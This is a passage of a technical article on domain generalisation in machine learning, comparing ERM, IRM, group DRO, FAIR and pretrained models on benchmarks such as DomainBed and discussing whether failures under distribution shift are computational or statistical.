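3. Lattice basis reduction, a polynomial-time method, finds small whole numbers that satisfy it.
4. Once the learner knows these values, it can find the hidden direction by solving ordinary linear equations.

Any measurement noise that is not exponentially small in d destroys the relation, so the method would not work on patients' records. It also needs discrete values along the hidden direction, so it does not give an efficient TDS learner for general halfspaces.

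SQ bounds can be unreliable even when the data contain noise. For example, spectral methods can estimate the four-way array of Maleki and colleagues from fewer noisy samples than efficient SQ algorithms need. The difference is largest when the array is not symmetric. In that case, for a side length of 100 and ignoring constants, efficient SQ algorithms need about 100 million samples and spectral methods about 10,000. Researchers have adjusted the SQ model to remove this discrepancy, but Maleki and colleagues consider the adjustments post hoc, designed to reproduce a gap that researchers already believed in.

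## What does the gap imply for algorithm design?

When a model fails in a new environment, its developer needs to know whether a better algorithm, more data or a different assumption would have helped. Hardness theorems concern worst cases, so they cannot settle this for a particular data set. Benchmarks give some evidence: since 2020, most methods designed for domain generalisation have gained little over well-tuned ERM. Where the cause of a failure is clear, it has been too little data or a wrong assumption about the shift rather than an intractable search.

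### DomainBed tested the methods under equal conditions

By 2020, papers on domain generalisation used different data sets, network sizes and tuning procedures, which made their results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to remove these differences. Two of its seven image data sets have artificial environments, with handwritten digits in different colours or at different angles. The other five have natural ones, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons of the same kinds of object, or wildlife pictures from different cameras.

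Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each of nine algorithms and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose the settings on spare data from the training environments, ERM's average accuracy was 67.0 per cent. The best method was CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of learned features match across environments, with 67.2 per cent. IRM reached 66.0 and group DRO 65.5. Choosing the settings on the test environment, which a developer normally cannot do, raised ERM's average to 68.9 and the best method's to 69.4.

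ERM also outperformed the best published results. On one data set of photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, it reached 85.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.5 for the previous best method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning explain this, and note that the same changes might also improve rival methods.

On the coloured digits, the averages hide how much accuracy depends on which environment is used for testing. With settings chosen on the training environments, all nine methods averaged between 51.5 and 52.0 per cent, which is close to what a simple calculation predicts. When the environment with reversed colours is used for training, colour is nearly useless in the pooled data, and a network that relies on shape can reach 75 per cent. When that environment is used for testing, colour is the best predictor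 in the training data but is right only 10 per cent of the time in the test. Averaging 75, 75 and 10 per cent over the three possible test environments gives about 53 per cent.

IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ERM 58.5 when their settings were chosen on the test environment. IRM can therefore find networks that depend much less on colour, but a developer who compares networks on held-out training data will prefer the ones that use colour.

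### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ERM is also hard to beat on WILDS, a collection of data sets with real-world shifts, and in federated learning, where the data stay with their separate owners. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and chose all settings using the training environments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a model trained directly on the test environment.

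| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions in different kitchens** | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| **Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures** | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| **Motor faults under different operating conditions** | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| **Sentiment in different video collections** | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults. The larger problem for a developer is that the ranking of methods changes from task to task. MBCD, the best method for kitchens, came last on motor faults, below ERM. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test results also overstates how well specialised methods would work for someone who had to choose in advance.

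### Large pretrained models raise accuracy, but not through invariance

Many recent methods start from a model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of examples. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open version of CLIP on five DomainBed data sets. They also scored how closely the model had matched each test image with its correct label before fine-tuning. They excluded the images with the lowest scores, many of which were mislabeled, and those with the highest, which often contained the label as text. They then split the remaining images at a chosen score.

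| Average accuracy (per cent) | Before fine-tuning | ERM | Best method | Trained on all environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All test images** | 71.5 | 65.5 | 78.1 | 86.8 |
| **Images with a close match** | 79.0 | 71.1 | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| **Images with a poor match** | 48.1 | 47.0 | 57.2 | 75.8 |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the pretrained model worse. CORAL, which is designed to make features invariant, scored 65.0 per cent, slightly below ERM. The methods that did well keep the model close to its pretrained state or average its weights during training. On closely matched images, the best of them comes within about 6 percentage points of a model trained on all environments, but on poorly matched images it is almost 19 points behind. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly use what the model learned in pretraining instead of learning new features.

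Newer results fit this account. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) reports that methods based on such image-and-text models consistently outperform the classical ones, and its own method needs no images from the training environments. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) tested several methods on a range of pretrained networks and found that the gains of leading competing methods often nearly disappear, or become losses, when the network is already strong. For medical images, *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained model worked significantly worse on every data set than its own method, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

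High scores may also overstate how well these models extrapolate. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds the standard benchmarks too easy for large models and suggests that pretraining data may include the test images. A model pretrained on millions of cartoons does not have to extrapolate to classify a cartoon of a dog, even if the benchmark's training set contains only photographs.

### Are these failures computational?

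The clearest evidence about causes comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who trained networks on data where a misleading feature predicts the label for most examples. In one data set, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Group DRO classified every training image correctly, but only 76.9 per cent of test images in its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where gender predicts hair colour, its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1 per cent, the same as for ERM.

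The training loss was close to zero in every group, so the optimisation had succeeded and the failure was statistical. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird images showed water birds on land, and a network can memorise 56 images without learning what they have in common. Sagawa and colleagues then increased the penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000 for the birds and 1,000 for the celebrities, so that the networks could no longer memorise everything. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 and 86.7 per cent, while ERM's fell to 21.3 and 37.8 per cent, because a network that cannot fit every example minimises its average loss by fitting the common examples rather than the rare ones.

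The failure on the coloured digits has another cause. Training can produce a better network, as IRM's result with settings chosen on the test environment shows. The mistake is choosing the settings as if test data would resemble training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every method, including ERM, relies on an assumption of this kind that nobody can test in advance.

Invariance methods may also address a problem that most DomainBed data sets don't have. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, apart from the coloured digits, the data sets were not designed to contain misleading correlations that change between environments. A method that removes such correlations has little to gain on those data sets. In tests on clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains over ERM only when the misleading correlation was extreme,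 and even then accuracy stayed far below that of an ideal model that ignored it.

Many failures remain unexplained. On wildlife pictures, the best method of Teterwak and colleagues reached 58.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.4 per cent for a model that had also trained on pictures from the test cameras, so the network can evidently represent a good classifier. But the second model had labels that the first never saw. The first model's training data could lack the necessary information, or the method could have failed to extract it. To tell which, we would need the best possible predictor from the first model's training data, and nobody can search all the settings of a large neural network to find it.

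### A test that separates the causes

For a small problem, such a search is possible. A developer can build a planted problem, meaning artificial data with a known invariant set, and give it 15 input variables. These have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. At half an hour for 25 variables, an exhaustive search with 15 takes about two seconds, so the developer can repeat it on many data sets. The test has four steps:

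1. Generate data from at least two environments at several sample sizes, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 records, and also calculate the exact covariances.
2. Score all 32,768 subsets with the efficient method's own objective and keep the best.
3. Run the efficient method on the same data.
4. Measure how far each result is from the planted predictor, and compare the objective values.

| As the data grow | The efficient method improves | The efficient method stalls |
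|---|---|---|
| **The exhaustive search improves** | No obstacle in this problem | The obstacle is computational |
| **The exhaustive search stalls** | The efficient method benefits from something the objective leaves out | The obstacle is the data or the assumptions |

An efficient method on its own can stop improving as the number of records grows. This happens in the example with Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise and an effect X₃ when irrelevant inputs bring the total to 15 and the two causes have a correlation of 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. A method that tests one variable at a time discards both causes, as well as X₃, and predicts zero. Its mean squared distance from the invariant predictions is 5 in the first environment and 7 in the second, however many records it has. The exhaustive search finds X₁ and X₂, and its error shrinks towards zero with more records.

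However, this does not prove that the problem is hard for every efficient method. The penalty with an adjustable computing budget solves this example once it is allowed to test pairs. The developer should therefore try several methods and repeat the test with 10, 12 and 18 variables to see how quickly the computation needed to succeed grows.

Comparing objective values helps confirm the diagnosis. If the search finds a subset with a much better value than the efficient method did, the efficient method has failed to optimise the objective. If the values are about equal but both predictors are wrong, better optimisation would not help.

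When both methods stall, the developer can run the search with exact covariances to tell whether the cause is too little data or a wrong assumption. If the search succeeds with exact covariances but not with 50,000 records, the developer needs more records. If it still fails, either the environments are too similar to identify the invariant set or the objective is unsuitable. For the NP-hardness construction with nine clauses, this test would show a shortage of data, because identifying the construction's conflicting options takes about 7 million records.

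A planted problem is informative only if it resembles the real problem. The developer can start with the real inputs, generate a label from a few of them, and replace some of the others with artificial effects of that label.

### Gradient methods can find invariant sets

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, carried out much of this comparison. Their method, FAIR, looks for a predictor g that uses a set S of variables and minimises

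(average loss) + (γ/2) × Σₑ Eₑ[(g(X) − best prediction from S in environment e)²].

The second part is zero only if g is the best predictor from S in every environment. Since the best predictions are unknown, FAIR fits a second function to the errors of g in each environment, using only the variables in S. Any pattern in the errors that this function captures adds to the penalty.

The choice of S would normally require a search over all subsets. FAIR gives each variable a number w and includes the variable with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Gradient descent cannot adjust an on–off choice, so the Gumbel trick replaces it with a smooth switch,

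1/(1 + e^((L − w)/τ)),

where L is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls during training. For w = 2 and L = 1, the switch is at 0.73 when τ = 1 and at 0.99995 when τ = 0.1. Training thus starts with partly included variables and ends with choices that are almost definite.

Gu and colleagues tested a linear version of FAIR on simulated data with 70 input variables and two environments. The label had at least five direct causes and at least five direct effects, and the relationships among the other variables differed at random between the environments. An exhaustive search would have to check about 1.2 × 10²¹ subsets. Over 50 runs, ordinary regression on the pooled data had a median squared error in the coefficients of about 1.5, which did not fall with more data. FAIR's median error was about 0.01 with 1,000 records per environment.

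FAIR's training was unstable, and its coefficients approached the correct values more slowly than those of an ordinary regression on the true causes. Gu and colleagues therefore kept only the variables whose inclusion probability exceeded 0.9 and ran an ordinary regression on those. With 5,000 records per environment, this was almost as accurate as the regression on the true causes.

In a 15-variable version of the experiment, FAIR's gradient method and an exhaustive search both converged to the correct coefficients, as did EILLS, so there was no sign of a computational obstacle. ICP, IRM and a third competing method did not converge to them. ICP also tests every subset, so its failure cannot be due to an incomplete search.

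In a physical experiment, light passed through two rotating polarisers, and the task was to find which of 11 variables directly determined a sensor's reading. The true causes were known from the design of the apparatus. With 1,000 measurements from each of two environments, a neural version of FAIR found all five causes: three light intensities and two polariser angles. The linear version missed the angles because their effect is not linear. A network trained on all the variables relied on another sensor reading, and the share of variance it explained fell by 0.2 when the experimenters strongly disturbed that reading. A network that used only the true causes explained about 91 per cent of the variance, and FAIR's predictions stayed almost as good.

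FAIR also performed well on bird photographs when the usual link between bird and background was reversed in the test environment. In one training environment, 95 per cent of water birds and 90 per cent of land birds appeared on their usual background, and in the other, 75 and 70 per cent did. In the test environment, only 2 per cent of each did. FAIR performed about as well as a linear model trained on photographs with random backgrounds, while IRM and group DRO did worse than an ordinary lasso trained on the second environment alone.

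These successes do not conflict with the NP-hardness of finding an invariant set. Gu and colleagues drew their simulated relationships at random and changed many of them at once, which gives gradient descent clear signals. The hardness proof instead uses covariances that are carefully balanced to make the answer hard to find. Nobody has established whether most real data are more like the simulations or the cases in the proof. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no polynomial-time method can always succeed without further structure, so a developer who uses FAIR has no guarantee that its answer is right.

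### What each design choice gives up

| Design choice | What the developer gains | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard against fewer shifts** | Efficient training, if the losses are convex and the shifts are mixtures | Protection against all other shifts |
| **Assume more structure** | A polynomial-time method with a guarantee | The guarantee, if the assumption is wrong |
| **Collect more informative environments** | A simpler learning problem | Time and money |
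| **Use unlabelled test data** | Settings that suit the test environment | The ability to prepare before test data arrive |
| **Abstain** | Few errors on unfamiliar inputs | Answers to some or all of those inputs |
| **Accept an approximate solution** | A method that runs on large problems | Certainty that no better solution exists |

A guarantee that covers fewer shifts is weaker, but it is not always easier to compute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes quantile risk minimisation, a compromise between average and worst-case risk. With 20 training hospitals and a 90 per cent quantile, the learner minimises the third-highest risk and ignores the two hospitals above it. This avoids excessive caution about a few unusual hospitals, but the objective can have several local minima even if each hospital's risk has only one. For example, if two environments have risks (β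 − 1)² and (β + 1)², the higher of the two risks at each β has a single local minimum at β = 0, whereas the lower has one at −1 and another at 1.

The method of Wang and colleagues assumes more structure, namely that environments differ only by noise added to the inputs, and finds the causal coefficients by gradient descent. Unlike EILLS, it allows hidden factors that influence both the inputs and the label. But it requires the variance of the label's unexplained part to be the same in every environment. A hospital with less reliable diagnoses would violate this condition even if the causes of the disease were the same there.

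An environment that breaks a misleading correlation can make the search unnecessary. ERM does not rely on colour in the digit data once the training environments include the reversed one, and an ordinary lasso works when trained on photographs with random backgrounds. Garg and colleagues prove similar gains from diverse environments in more general settings. Labels from the test environment are better still. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a small labelled set of them.

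**Abstention.** PQ and TDS learners come with guarantees, but these learners are not available for large neural networks. Developers of such networks usually rely on the model's confidence to decide when it should abstain. Improving accuracy can make this confidence less useful. Dong and colleagues tested how well models detect their own mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, and found that some specialised methods improved accuracy but made models less trustworthy.

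FAIR, the budgeted penalty, and stopping an exact solver early are all forms of approximation. The solver's bound on the remaining error covers only the objective, though, and a nearly optimal objective value does not guarantee that the chosen variables are nearly right.

### Unlabelled test data can set the right penalty

Under covariate shift, unlabelled test inputs can help even when the learner must make a prediction for every input. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) prove this for kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Their result covers linear, logistic and Poisson regression, which predict quantities, probabilities and counts respectively.

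These methods include a penalty λ that keeps the fitted function smooth. The best λ depends on where the test inputs lie. If many of them fall where training examples are scarce, a value chosen on training data can be unsuitable. Weill and Wang choose it as follows:

1. Split the labelled training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, train one candidate model for each of several values of λ. For 10,000 examples, the theorem uses 15 values, each twice the one before.
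3. On the second half, train a separate model with a very small penalty, and use it to predict a label for every test input.
4. Select the candidate that fits these predicted labels best.

The model in step 3 needs a small penalty because systematic errors in its predictions could favour the wrong candidate, while random errors largely cancel out across the test inputs. For yes-or-no labels, the model must output probabilities, since rounding 0.6 up to 1 would reward overconfident candidates.

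The error depends on an effective sample size n_eff, roughly the number of labelled test examples that would be as useful as the n training examples. If no region of inputs is more than B times as likely in testing as in training, n_eff is at least n/B. With n₀ unlabelled test inputs, the excess risk is at most of order

n_eff^(−2a/(2a+1)) + 1/n₀,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where a larger a means a smoother class of functions. For a = 1, 10,000 training examples and B = 10, the first term is at most about 0.01, compared with 0.002 without a shift. In an extreme case, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every test input equals 0.5. The effective sample size is then only about √n, or 100, and the first term is about 0.05.

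Few unlabelled inputs are needed. With 10,000 training examples and a mild shift, about 460 unlabelled inputs make the second term no larger than the first. In the extreme case, where the first term is larger, about 22 are enough.

When B is bounded, this rate matches a known lower bound for squared loss, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound applies even to learners that are given the test distribution and B, whereas Weill and Wang's method is given neither. Training each of its models is a convex problem, so for this class a single efficient method adapts to a shift of unknown size at essentially the best possible rate.

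The theorem assumes that the labelling rule stays the same, that the true function belongs to the class, and that test inputs lie within the training support. It therefore covers neither Blum's sequences nor the portable scanner.
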